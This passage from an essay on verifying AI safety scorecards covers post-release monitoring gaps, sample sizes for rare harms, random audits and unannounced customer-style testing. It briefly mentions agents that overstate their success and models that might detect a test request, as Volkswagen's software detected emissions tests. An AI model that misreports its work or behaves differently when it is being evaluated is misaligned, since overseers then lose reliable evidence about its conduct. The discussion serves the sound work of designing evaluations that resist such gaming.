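The third warning sign requires information about what happens after a model's release, which is often missing. In March 2026 NIST released a report on this problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. Some participants named Goodhart's law as a major challenge for monitoring itself, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to find instead of where the problem is.

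Several other problems described in the report limit how well outcome data can check a scorecard. Participants saw little incentive for companies to report incidents, and complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage. Reliable labels for whether an AI system's output was right often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Developers of open-weight models may be unable to track how people use them. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often monitoring fails, but some participants came from companies that develop and deploy AI and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own industry's monitoring.

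Even with complete data, confirming a ranking of rare harms would be slow. Suppose a scorecard rates one model as twice as safe as another, and the true rates of serious harm are 1 and 2 per 100,000 conversations. Researchers would need about 2.3 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and they would have to notice every case of harm. If the rates were 2% and 4%, they would need only about 1,100 conversations with each. Outcome data are therefore much better for checking a scorecard's claims about common faults, such as agents that overstate their success, than its claims about catastrophes. In both cases, the two models would need similar users doing similar work.

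Outcome data can also become a target, as incident counts do when buyers use them to compare developers. Gasser and colleagues therefore advise regulators to treat monitoring after release as another instrument that may become less reliable. Records kept by others, such as a hospital's review of a chatbot's advice, are harder for a developer to influence, but the hospital may have its own reasons not to disclose mistakes.

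### Audits and unannounced tests

An independent auditor can examine things that a scorecard's readers can't, including hidden test items, raw results and whether the tested model is the one on sale. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they questioned how far anyone can trust a company's monitoring of its own compliance, and that outside evaluations are often one-off events. A single audit provides little evidence about a model that its developer changes a month later.

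Auditors do not need to check everything if companies cannot predict what they will check. Suppose a company has faked 3 of 37 indicators, and an auditor picks 4 at random and investigates them thoroughly enough to expose any fake. The chance of catching the company is 30%. To deter it, the penalty would have to be more than three times what it gained from the fakes. If the auditor announces the four indicators in advance, the company can correct any fakes among them first, and the chance of catching it drops to nearly zero.

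An auditor that depends on the rated company for its next contract has an incentive not to look too closely. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, which makes them less likely to all miss the same fault for the same reason. Even an honest audit may confirm only that a company followed its own procedure, as with EY's examination of Meta's figures.

Companies can also prepare for audits as they do for tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and changed how the engine ran during the test. Measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road could expose this, but a stricter laboratory limit would not have. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is for evaluators to buy access as ordinary customers, without telling the developer, and send new requests worded as real users would word them. The developer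 could not give the evaluators a specially prepared version, although the model might still detect that a clumsy request was a test.
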